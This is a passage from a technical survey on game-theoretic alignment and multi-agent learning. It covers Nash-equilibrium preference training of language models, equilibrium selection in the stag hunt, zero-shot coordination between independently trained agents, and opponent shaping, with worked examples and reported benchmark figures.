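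If all players share one judge and the score is the average win rate over opponents, as in the paper's idealised update, a policy that is a best response to one copy of itself is also a best response to $n-1$ copies. Adding opponents therefore changes how training proceeds but not the equilibrium it approaches. Wu and colleagues state that the average policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. When each player has a different judge, the game becomes general-sum and this guarantee no longer holds.

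They trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds and compared the result with models trained by other methods.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| Multiplayer, one judge | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| Multiplayer, three judges | 56.0–59.6% | 50.3–51.2% |

DPO is a widely used method that trains directly on comparisons under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Arena-Hard is a second automated test that uses difficult requests. Wu and colleagues report one score per method, but in Nan and colleagues' experiments, repeated runs of the same method typically differed by one to three points on both tests. The 1.2-point lead over INPO on AlpacaEval 2 could therefore easily be chance, though the 4.2-point lead on Arena-Hard is more convincing.

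Both groups trained on feedback from reward models that give each answer a single score. Preferences based on such scores cannot form cycles, so neither group's results show that these methods handle cycles. Any real improvement must come from something else, such as steadier training, and methods that use an ordinary reward might achieve it too.

### Computing the mixture without training

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) leave the language model unchanged. For each prompt, they draw $N$ answers, use a preference model to compare every pair, and find the equilibrium of the resulting table with a linear program. This equilibrium is a probability distribution over the answers, from which they sample the reply. The method works even for a model available only through a commercial interface, but 64 answers require 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

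With 64 samples, the win rate against reference answers rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on a summarisation dataset, from 44.1% to 68.8% on a dataset of general requests, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on an instruction-following dataset. For each figure, a language model judged responses to 100 prompts. The summarisation result matched that of a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO.

The accompanying theory shows how much the guarantee weakens without the assumption of a single reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs drawn from the base model, and let $C$ be the inverse of the probability of the base model's rarest answer. Hosseini and colleagues prove that their method's duality gap is at most $3\varepsilon C$, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With a scalar reward, the corresponding loss grows only with the square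 root of a coverage measure that concerns the best policy alone.

A small average error can hide a large error about a single pair of answers. With 100 equally likely answers, there are 4,950 pairs. A preference model that is wrong by 28 percentage points about one pair and exactly right about the rest has a root-mean-square error of only 0.4 points. If that pair includes the answer that appears to beat all the others, no method can tell which of the two is better, and in the worse case some rival wins at least 57% of the time. For free-form text, the rarest answer is so improbable that $3\varepsilon C$ exceeds any possible gap, so the guarantee is informative only when the model chooses from a short list.

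### When the preferences are uncertain

Ahmed and colleagues address errors in the preference model directly. An ordinary equilibrium can rest on margins so slim that a little noise would reverse them. They therefore look for a policy that does well against the worst rival under the worst plausible preferences. Starting from the estimated probabilities $p^*$, their uncertainty set contains every $p$ for which

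$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p^*_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-p^*_{ij}}\Big]\le\rho.$$

The radius $\rho$ limits the total change across all pairs. In the three-answer example, reducing a 60% majority to an even split counts 0.02 toward this limit, and doing the same to the 80% majority counts 0.22. With 40 comparisons per pair, sampling error alone would justify a radius of roughly 0.1.

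With that budget and no KL penalty, the worst case is that people prefer C to A much less often than the data suggested. The 20/20/60 mixture then wins only 36% of the time against A. Changing the mixture to 35% A, 12% B and 53% C raises the worst-case win rate to almost 40%. If the original estimates were right, the new mixture still wins at least 47.7% of the time, compared with 50% for the original one.

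If the true preferences lie inside the set, the policy with the best worst-case win rate is guaranteed to win at least that often, again leaving aside the KL penalty. That policy is hard to find because the rival and the preferences vary together. Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier game with four players: the policy, its rival, the preferences, and a penalty weight $\gamma$ on exceeding the budget. They prove that the average policy approaches the best worst-case value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, apart from an error of up to $\rho\gamma_{\min}$, where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest $\gamma$ allowed.

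The proof needs $\gamma_{\min}$ to be at least $1/(4\beta)$, so this error term is at least $\rho/(4\beta)$. In the first experiment, $\beta=0.05$ and $\rho$ is between 0.1 and 0.4, which puts this lower bound between 0.5 and 2. Since a win rate can't exceed 1, the result guarantees almost nothing for these values unless a further condition removes the error. It also applies only to a finite list of answers per prompt.

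The experiments test variants of the method that the guarantee does not cover. In 60 small games with one slim margin and two wide ones, when training and testing used the same radius, the robust policy always had a better worst case than the policy from ordinary Nash training. At $\rho=0.2$, the improvement was 3.1 percentage points, 96% of what was achievable. But policies trained at $\rho=0.4$ were too cautious when the actual uncertainty was only 0.05, and did worse than the ordinary ones in all 60 games.

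The second experiment used eight candidate continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts and three simulated groups of readers, who liked detailed, concise or balanced writing. Ahmed and colleagues varied the proportions of the groups and found that the robust policy was preferred to the ordinary one in 77% to 99% of the mixtures, depending on the settings. A win of 50.1% counts the same as a win of 90%, so this result shows that the advantage is consistent but not how large it is.

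Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write summaries and had three unrelated language models judge the results. The robust version won 57.7% to 73.2% of comparisons in five of six configurations and 49.2% in the sixth. Because the judges had no part in training, this is the best evidence that the method helps when preferences shift. However, no people took part, and the best radius differed between judges.

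### What the opponent stands for

Cai and colleagues describe the Nash policy as one that no alternative dominates under the given preferences. This property depends on which answers are available and who judges them. If every candidate answer is false, the Nash policy is a mixture of false answers, but it still wins at least half its comparisons. It may also simply be the most flattering policy if the judges reward flattery.

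In these methods, the opponent is used during training to supply alternative answers for the judge to compare. Its answer doesn't affect what happens when a user acts on the first player's answer. Suppose hunters ask a model whether to hunt stag or hare, and 70% of labelers prefer the advice "stag". Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is to always say "stag", because no other answer beats it. But a hunter who follows that advice catches nothing if their partner hunts hare.

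Learning about that outcome requires comparisons of joint behaviour and a reward for each hunter, and then a choice between equilibria with different payoffs. The win-rate guarantee also does not apply if two companies train assistants this way and have them bargain with each other, because bargaining is a different game, with payoffs that no labeler judged. Even when a policy is trained on the game it will actually play, self-play can leave weaknesses that an unfamiliar opponent exploits, as researchers found with Go programs.

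## Choosing among several equilibria

Even when every fitted reward is correct, training in the stag hunt can end with both hunters hunting the stag or both taking hares, and the Nash gap is zero in either case. Engineers have to choose which equilibrium they want. Otherwise, the result depends on the algorithm and its starting point.

The risk is greater when different companies train the agents. One company's hunters may settle on stags and another's on hares, and each pair passes its own company's tests. If one hunter from each company then hunts together, the stag hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3, a lower total than at either equilibrium. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines conventions by this kind of compatibility, so policies with compatible conventions earn a high joint return when paired. Agents need to agree on a convention, preferably one with a high return, because some conventions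 yield much higher returns than others.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two criteria for choosing among equilibria in 1988. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player earns more at it, as both hunters do at the joint hunt. *Risk dominance* depends on what players lose by deviating alone. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses.

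A hunter who abandons the joint hunt gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, so the product is $1\times1=1$. A hunter who abandons (Hare, Hare) gets 0 instead of 3, so the product is $3\times3=9$. The larger product makes (Hare, Hare) risk-dominant. This is because a hunter who knows nothing about the partner, and so treats the partner's two choices as equally likely, expects 2 on average from Stag and 3 from Hare. Harsanyi and Selten favoured the payoff-dominant equilibrium in such cases, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995.

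Learning with occasional mistakes often favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a population whose members meet at random and revise their choices one at a time. If 100 hunters all hunt hares, 75 would have to choose Stag by mistake before the two choices became equally good, whereas if they all hunt stags, only 25 would have to choose Hare by mistake. When mistakes are rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hares.

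Agents that like risk can reverse this. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average of an uncertain reward $R$ with $\frac1\rho\log\mathbb E[e^{\rho R}]$, which gives extra weight to good outcomes when $\rho$ is positive. In a large population playing the stag hunt, the joint hunt wins in the long run once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.61. At that value, a hunter values an even chance of 4 or 0 as highly as a certain 3, although the gamble is worth only 2 on average.

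*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows the drawback in an experiment with a multi-step stag hunt. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stags and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse hunted hares and earned about 20. When the experimenters perturbed a partner's behaviour, the stag hunters lost much of their return, while the hare hunters lost little. An engineer who steers agents to the better equilibrium this way therefore needs some assurance about how the agents' future partners will behave.

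### Improving one agent at a time

The idealised version of MAGPIE, which changes one agent's policy at a time and keeps only improvements, always stops at a Nash equilibrium.

The procedure can stop at an equilibrium even when another outcome is better for both hunters. Suppose each hunter receives the sum of their rewards, which is 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if one does and 6 if neither does. From (Hare, Hare), either hunter switching to Stag lowers the total from 6 to 3, so the procedure rejects the change and stops immediately. (Hare, Hare) is an equilibrium, but (Stag, Stag) would give each hunter 8. The procedure misses it even though the hunters have identical interests, because reaching it requires both to switch at once and the procedure tries only one change at a time.

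If one hunter starts at the stag and the other starts by taking hares, the outcome depends on who moves first. The total rises to 8 if the hare hunter moves first and to 6 if the stag hunter does.

Gradual learning can get stuck at the same equilibria. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) proves that, for a broad family of learning rules, the stable equilibria are the *strict* ones, where any player who deviates alone is worse off. Both non-randomising equilibria of the stag hunt are strict. A theorem that training converges to an equilibrium is therefore no evidence that the equilibrium is good. Engineers can train from several starting points and keep the best run. They can also let small groups of agents change strategies together, but the number of combinations to try grows quickly with group size.

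### Maximising the total reward

Summing the rewards does help agents that haven't settled on an equilibrium. If the partner chooses Stag with probability $p$, the expected total is $3+5p$ for a hunter who chooses Stag and $6-3p$ for one who chooses Hare. Stag is better once $p$ exceeds 3/8, whereas with individual rewards the threshold was 3/4. Hunters who start by choosing at random would therefore move towards the joint hunt with the summed reward, but away from it with their own rewards.

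Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total reward involves a value judgement that a unit of reward counts equally whoever receives it, and that its distribution doesn't matter. That is reasonable for a company that owns a whole fleet of robots, but harder to defend for agents with different owners, whose fitted rewards may not even share a scale. Equilibria can also tie on total reward, as they do for the couple who prefer different venues, where the rewards in both good outcomes add up to 3.

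Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, study a related choice of weights. Each of their agents has several objectives, such as throughput and fairness for a traffic signal, and at equilibrium no agent can improve one objective without worsening another. They prove that every such equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for some set of positive weights on the objectives, so the weights and the solver determine which equilibrium a developer gets. Their second algorithm explores the game before anyone chooses the weights. Developers can then compute and compare equilibria for several sets of weights, if they can solve each resulting game.

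### Staying close to human play

An agent that will work with people may do better at an equilibrium they already play than at a superior one they have never seen. The best-known evidence comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players compete for territory but need each other's support. An earlier agent, DORA, had learned the game from scratch by self-play and did well with copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, instead trained an agent called Diplodocus with the objective

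$$u_i(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected reward and $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates human players. During training, $\beta$ varied to represent players who stick more or less closely to human habits.

In a tournament of 200 games without negotiation, one agent played six people in each game. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The error margins were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Agents that started self-play from a human-like policy but trained without the penalty drifted away from human play as training continued.

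The stag hunt shows how the penalty selects an equilibrium. If people choose Stag with probability $\tau$, the agents' own probability $p$ must satisfy

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}+\frac{4p-3}{\beta}\right).$$

At $\beta=1$ there is one equilibrium for each $\tau$. Agents choose Stag 98% of the time if people choose it 95% of the time, but only 6% if people choose it half the time, and 0.3% if people choose it 5% of the time. At $\beta=0.2$, stag and hare equilibria both exist even when people choose Stag 95% of the time, so a light penalty doesn't determine which one the agents reach.

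Language-model training uses a similar penalty, usually to keep the model stable. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, argues that the penalty can also be used to choose an equilibrium. In five small games with many equilibria, Leal set the reference policy to a chosen equilibrium and then trained by self-play, updating the reference along the way. The resulting probabilities were within 0.007 of the target on average. The experiment shows that developers can steer training, but not that anyone gains from it, because these were two-player zero-sum games, whose equilibria all have the same value.

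Driving offers more practical evidence. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated cars only for reaching their destinations without crashing or leaving the road. After pure self-play, the cars caused a collision in 2.1% of tests among recorded human traffic. With an added penalty for departing from a policy fitted to just 30 minutes of human driving, the collision rate fell to 0.7%, but the cars left the road in 1.4% of tests instead of 0.6%. The recorded drivers couldn't react, so the tests show how well the cars fit in with human habits but not how people would respond to them.

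This approach assumes that existing customs are worth keeping. That is sensible for which side of the road to drive on, but if people have settled for hunting hares when they would all do better hunting stag together, the penalty will keep the agents hunting hares too.

### Conventions a stranger could infer

Sometimes there is no human play to copy and the partner is another developer's agent. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but a separately trained partner will probably have settled on another. Strangers who pick among the nine at random earn 0.11 on average. Both should pull the tenth, because it is the only lever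 they can single out without prior agreement.

Other-Play builds this reasoning into the training objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where $J$ is the shared return and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a swap of two identical levers. A policy scores well only if it works however the partner has labelled things.

Hu and colleagues tested colour relabelling in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. It raised the average score of pairs of separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, and agents still scored about 24 with the partners they trained with. In a trial with 20 people, a stronger version averaged 15.75, compared with 9.15 for a self-play agent.

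Other-Play rests on the value judgement that predictability justifies giving up some reward, a tenth in the lever game. It also can't help players coordinate when symmetry leaves them no way to tell their options apart. Swapping the couple's venues leaves their summed reward unchanged, so each person can only choose at random, and they meet half the time. In the stag hunt, swapping Stag and Hare changes the summed reward, so Other-Play with that reward recommends hunting the stag together.

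Agents that follow Other-Play exactly can still fail to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of a two-round lever game. Players who choose the same lever in the first round can then both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan is optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will not match a partner who switches. Other-Play also requires developers to know the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) removes that requirement by learning symmetries from interaction, and reports much better coordination between agents that were not trained together than with the symmetries Other-Play originally used.

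Language models can also reason about what a stranger would find natural, but they don't always agree. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob for free by turning a light on or leaving it off. A correct guess by Bob earns the pair 10, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can instead show Bob the animal, which earns them a certain 5. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for cat and GPT-5.2 treated it as the signal for dog, so they failed when paired. If Bob acts on the signal, signalling earns more on average than showing the animal only when the two interpretations match more than 75% of the time, the same threshold as in the stag hunt.

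Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short written principle telling them not to rely on arbitrary conventions. The agents switched to the safe option in this game, but they also chose it in games where they could have established a convention as they played.

Newer models did much better in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). Coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise programs, had two hours to write a policy that would work with independently written partners. The agents could test their programs only against themselves. The table shows average returns in one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game described earlier.

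| Method | With the partner from training | With a partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 |

Separate runs of one method can reasonably stand in for separate developers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found no meaningful difference between partners from separate runs and partners from separately written versions of the same algorithm. Programs written by different models also usually worked well together. The programs may coordinate partly because the models learned from similar text. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens.

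The instruction mattered as well as the model's ability. When Chirra and colleagues told the same models to maximise their return with copies of themselves, the more capable models got higher returns in self-play but had a larger gap between their returns with familiar and unfamiliar partners. They were better at finding private conventions when the objective rewarded doing so.

People sometimes agree on conventions beforehand, as many Hanabi players do. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points with a bot that follows a published set of these conventions, and 20.25 after reading the conventions. Chirra and colleagues then trained neural networks by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the programs' choices. These agents scored about 22 with that bot and 21 to 22 with bots trained on human games, better than any other method tested. A written agreement can therefore serve the same purpose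 as recordings of human play, and it also lets people choose a convention that nobody follows yet.

### Asking people to compare whole outcomes

Developers can also compute several equilibria, record the behaviour at each, and ask people which they prefer. For the stag hunt, people would compare (Stag, Stag) with (Hare, Hare). This comparison is the right one for choosing between outcomes already known to be stable, though it could not show whether the joint hunt is stable.

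Labelers can consider things the rewards omit, such as fairness between the agents or harm to bystanders. Instead of always sending the couple to the same venue, their labelers might prefer a coin toss, which would give each person 1.5 on average. The panel then makes the value judgement, and labelers who represent rival owners have the same reasons to exaggerate as before.

Direct evidence for this approach is sparse. In the Diplomacy study, three expert players reviewed whole games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They were comparing trained agents, though, and nobody used their answers to select an equilibrium.

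In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) study a game in which language models run social media accounts and choose how closely to reflect each group of users. An account gains from reflecting large groups and loses when it resembles the other accounts or contradicts itself. At equilibrium, every account may ignore the same group, even if each model was well aligned on its own. This is a reason to look at the outcome as a whole.

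Suppose there are two accounts and two groups, containing 80% and 20% of users. The penalty for contradiction is then the same whatever the accounts do. If an account loses 0.5 for fully overlapping with the other, it gets at least $0.8-0.5=0.3$ by reflecting the large group and at most 0.2 by reflecting the small one. Both accounts therefore choose the large group, and this is the only equilibrium, so a panel has no other to choose. If the overlap penalty is 1, there is an equilibrium in which each group has an account. When every equilibrium is unacceptable, developers or regulators have to change the incentives.

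### Which equilibria can be computed

All of these choices assume that someone can find the equilibria. No fast general method is known for finding even one Nash equilibrium. Finding a good one adds another difficulty, since Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player at least a given payoff. Training doesn't avoid the problem because, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out, if a central algorithm can't compute an equilibrium efficiently, agents can't learn one efficiently either.

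Solvers that do find an equilibrium may favour a particular kind. One common method starts with random play and follows the quantal response equilibrium as the players make fewer errors. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to a game for rating language models that had 128 equilibria in which players randomise, and found that it selected a risk-dominant one. In the stag hunt, the method selects the equilibrium in which everyone hunts hares. An engineer who uses this solver is therefore choosing risk dominance, perhaps unknowingly.

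Coarse correlated equilibria are much easier to work with. In a one-shot game, a linear program can find the one with the highest total reward, or the one that is best for the worst-off agent. For the couple, maximising the worst-off agent's reward gives the coin toss between venues.

The coin toss works only if both people see the same result. Learning agents can approach a coarse correlated equilibrium without a shared signal, but this guarantee covers the distribution of their joint actions over the course of learning, not the policies they hold at any moment. It therefore no longer applies if a developer freezes the final policies and deploys them separately.

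A coarse correlated equilibrium can also include *strictly dominated* actions, meaning actions for which some other choice is better whatever the other agents do. Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk showed in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) that such an equilibrium may consist entirely of these actions.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores −2 and a draw scores 0, and a player can add a pointless flourish to a move but loses 0.1 for doing so. Each round, a mediator picks a move at random and tells both players to make it with a flourish, so they always draw and each loses 0.1. A player who instead committed in advance to plain Rock would draw, win and lose equally often, for an average of $(0+1-2)/3=-0.33$. The same is true of plain Paper and Scissors, so neither player gains by opting out in advance. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated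 equilibrium, even though both players would score 0.1 more each round if they dropped the flourish.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that in some games, agents can play strictly dominated actions in every round even though their average regret shrinks as fast as possible. The proof uses algorithms chosen to behave badly, and common algorithms are safer. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) considers *mean-based* learners, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's. In two-player games, their play converges only to coarse correlated equilibria without dominated actions.

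When a mediator is available, the stricter correlated equilibrium is usually a better target for a one-shot game. A linear program is also enough to compute it, and it rules out strictly dominated actions because a player told to take one would always gain by disobeying.

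## Learning while other agents change

An equilibrium describes agents that have stopped changing, but during training all the agents are still changing, and each one's experience goes out of date as its partners improve. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a *stationary* environment, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines as one whose rewards and transitions follow the same rules at all times. Other learners make an agent's environment *non-stationary*, even when the game itself never changes.

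In the stag hunt, a hunter should choose Stag only if the partner chooses it more than 75% of the time. If the partner's rate rises from 60% to 90%, the hunter's better choice changes from Hare (an expected payoff of 3, against 2.4 for Stag) to Stag (3.6, against 3 for Hare).

### Rewards that go out of date

When the partner plays Stag 60% of the time, a Bradley-Terry labeler judging for the first hunter prefers a recording of Stag to a recording of Hare 46% of the time. A reward model that uses only the first hunter's action as input therefore ranks Hare first. When the partner plays Stag 90% of the time, the labeler prefers Stag 66% of the time, and a model fitted to those comparisons ranks Stag first. A model fitted in the earlier period ranks the actions incorrectly in the later one, however many comparisons it was fitted to.

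Such a model can be wrong even when the partner's rate stays the same. At 70%, the labeler prefers the Stag recordings 53% of the time, although Stag is worth only 2.8. This happens because a loss of 3 moves the labeler's answers only about twice as far from even odds as a gain of 1 does. When the model averages over unobserved choices, it therefore gives large losses too little weight.

A reward fitted to joint actions avoids both problems. Its four values for the first hunter (4, 0, 3 and 3) are correct whatever the partner does. But the data used to fit them can become inadequate as the hunters' behavior changes. If each hunter chose Stag 10% of the time when engineers made the recordings, joint hunts make up 1% of the data. If training later brings both hunters to 90%, joint hunts make up 81% of their play, but the reward for those hunts is still fitted to only 1% of the data.

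### Inferring preferences from someone who is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem because it assumes that the recorded agent already acts well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its example, the user of a film recommender tries several genres before finding out they like thrillers. A *predictor* observes the learner's actions, but not the rewards, and estimates the true reward $R^*$ at every step.

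They model the learner in two ways. A *no-regret learner* may behave in any manner, provided its total loss against the best action,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\max_a R^*(a)-R^*(a_t)\big]\le f(T),$$

grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. A *Boltzmann learner* chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\hat R_t(a))$, where $\hat R_t$ is its current estimate of the reward. The errors in $\hat R_t$, added up over time, must also grow more slowly than $T$.

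The three error measures require increasingly detailed knowledge. *Best-response distance* is the reward lost by always taking the action predicted to be best. The next measure is the KL divergence between the noisy choices implied by the estimated reward and those implied by the true reward. The strictest is the largest error in any action's estimated reward. The table gives the results that Abdel Sadek and colleagues list, which are the same for one situation and for many.

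| Learner | Best action | Noisy choice probabilities | Every action's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | guarantee | impossible | impossible |
| Boltzmann | open | open | guarantee |

For a no-regret learner in a single situation, the predictor can assign a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. Anyone who follows this prediction copies the learner one step late. With rewards between 0 and 1, the delay adds at most 1 to the loss, so the total loss is at most $1+f(T)$, where $f(T)$ bounds the learner's regret after $T$ steps. If the learner's regret after 10,000 steps is 100, the copier loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per step.

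A predictor that watches a learner take the same action at every step can infer almost nothing about the value of the other actions. The learner has no regret if its action is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and it also has no regret if all the actions are worth the same. The two cases produce identical records, so at every step any estimate is far from the truth in at least one of them. More observation doesn't help, and the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$.

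For several situations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a bound of $|S|+f(T)$, which allows one unit of loss for the first visit to each of the $|S|$ situations. The bound cannot hold where a mistake is permanent, because a first mistake can then cause more than one unit of loss. Suppose a traveller's first turning leads either to a valley full of game or to a desert with no way back. A learner who turns towards the valley has no regret, but a predictor that has seen nothing yet may guess the desert and then lose a unit at every later step.

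A Boltzmann learner reveals more about its rewards because it keeps trying inferior actions. The predictor counts how often the learner has chosen each action and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Early, ill-informed choices distort the counts, but they make up a smaller share as the learner continues. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another, $\lambda=1$, and the learner chooses uniformly at random for its first 100 steps, then with the Boltzmann probabilities for the true rewards. The estimated difference is 0.89 after 1,000 steps and 0.99 after 10,000. As with the noisy equilibria discussed earlier, the bound on the error gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer, and the predictor has to know $\lambda$.

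The open entries in the table are partly answered, at least for a single situation, because the guarantee in the last column implies weaker guarantees in the other two. If every estimated reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the action with the highest estimate has a true reward at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best, and the KL divergence is at most $2\lambda\varepsilon$. The conjecture is that a better method would not depend on the rarest action.

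### When several learners are watched at once

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a single learner, a fixed reward and fixed dynamics. With several learners, even copying a learner's last action can fail. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, and the learner has noticed the pattern and wins every round. The learner has no regret, but a predictor that recommends the learner's previous move loses every round.

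An extension would need a reward defined on joint actions and a predictor who sees what everyone does. The Boltzmann model would also need a new assumption, because a hunter's estimate of Stag's value has no fixed value to converge to while the partner is changing. Regret would need a new definition as well. *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that a no-regret guarantee is only as meaningful as the benchmark it uses. The usual benchmark holds the other agents' moves fixed, so it counts gains from defecting that a partner's retaliation would have eliminated.

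Changing partners can also help the observer. Under multiplicative weights, a common no-regret rule, the log-odds of choosing Stag over Hare change each round by

$$\eta\,\big[p_t\,d_S+(1-p_t)\,d_H\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learner's step size, $p_t$ is the partner's current rate of choosing Stag, and $d_S$ and $d_H$ are the hunter's advantages from Stag when the partner chooses Stag and Hare. A record of one equilibrium could not separate $d_S$ from $d_H$. Two rounds with different values of $p_t$ can, if the observer knows the rule and can measure the hunter's probabilities.

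An observer who can pay the agents can learn their preferences without knowing their learning rule. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a *principal* who can pay no-regret learners and send them private signals. The principal pays all agents but one to follow instructions, then keeps lowering the payment for whatever the remaining agent chooses. Over time, the average payments offset that agent's preferences and so reveal them. If the partner is paid to hunt the stag, the first hunter must be paid 1 more for the hare than for the stag to be indifferent between them, which gives $d_S$. Learners respond to their whole history, so the principal uses a separate signal for each test to keep earlier payments from distorting it. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

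Even this method recovers each agent's rewards only up to a term that depends on the others' actions. If each hunter's reward were 2 lower whenever the partner hunts the stag, every advantage from switching would stay the same, so the hunters would behave identically. But the joint hunt would be worth 2 to each and taking hares together would still be worth 3, which reverses the ranking of the two equilibria. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour, with or without payments, which equilibrium the agents prefer, but can learn this from a direct comparison of the two outcomes.

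### Keeping up with changing partners

The simplest way to handle changing agents during training is to collect new comparisons as their behaviour changes. Old comparisons of joint behaviour remain valid, so new ones can concentrate on outcomes that have recently become common. At least some should pair new behaviour with old, because comparisons measure only differences in reward. New comparisons keep the learned reward accurate but don't change the agents' incentives. Two hunters who each choose Stag 60% of the time will still drift towards hunting hares, even with a perfect reward model.

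An agent can also model its partner and respond to the partner's predicted behavior. To keep the model accurate, the agent has to discount old observations at the right rate. If a partner chose Stag 60% of the time for 150 hunts and 90% of the time for the next 50, the average over all 200 hunts is 67.5%, and an agent relying on it wrongly keeps hunting hares. The last 20 hunts give an estimate near 90%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Using fewer recent hunts lets the agent adapt faster but makes its estimate noisier.

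Training against varied partners prepares an agent to work out what kind of partner it has. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn strategies that reacted only to the previous round. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing. They learned to cooperate with each other, whereas agents that trained only against another learner, or that received a description of their opponent, ended up defecting.

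Weis and colleagues attribute the result to *extortion*, in which one agent makes cooperation its partner's best available choice but keeps the larger share. Agents that adapt to their partner within a game are open to extortion. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a second agent against it, the second learned to extort the first. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. Variety among partners matters because it gives agents a reason to adapt.

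A more ambitious response is to account for one's own influence. Suppose a partner who chooses Stag 60% of the time raises that rate by 5 percentage points whenever the first hunter chooses Stag. If the first hunter always chooses Stag, it can expect to earn 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 less than it would from hares on the first three hunts, and the same on the fourth. The next three hunts make up the loss, and every later hunt is a gain. An agent that only predicts its partner's current behaviour would take the hare on the first hunt and never discover this gain.

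### From LOLA to model-free shaping

*Opponent shaping* means choosing one's own behaviour partly for its effect on what others learn. The best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), dates from 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters $\theta_1$ to raise its value $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ while treating the opponent's parameters $\theta_2$ as fixed. LOLA instead raises

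$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big),$$

its value after the opponent has taken one learning step of size $\eta$. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

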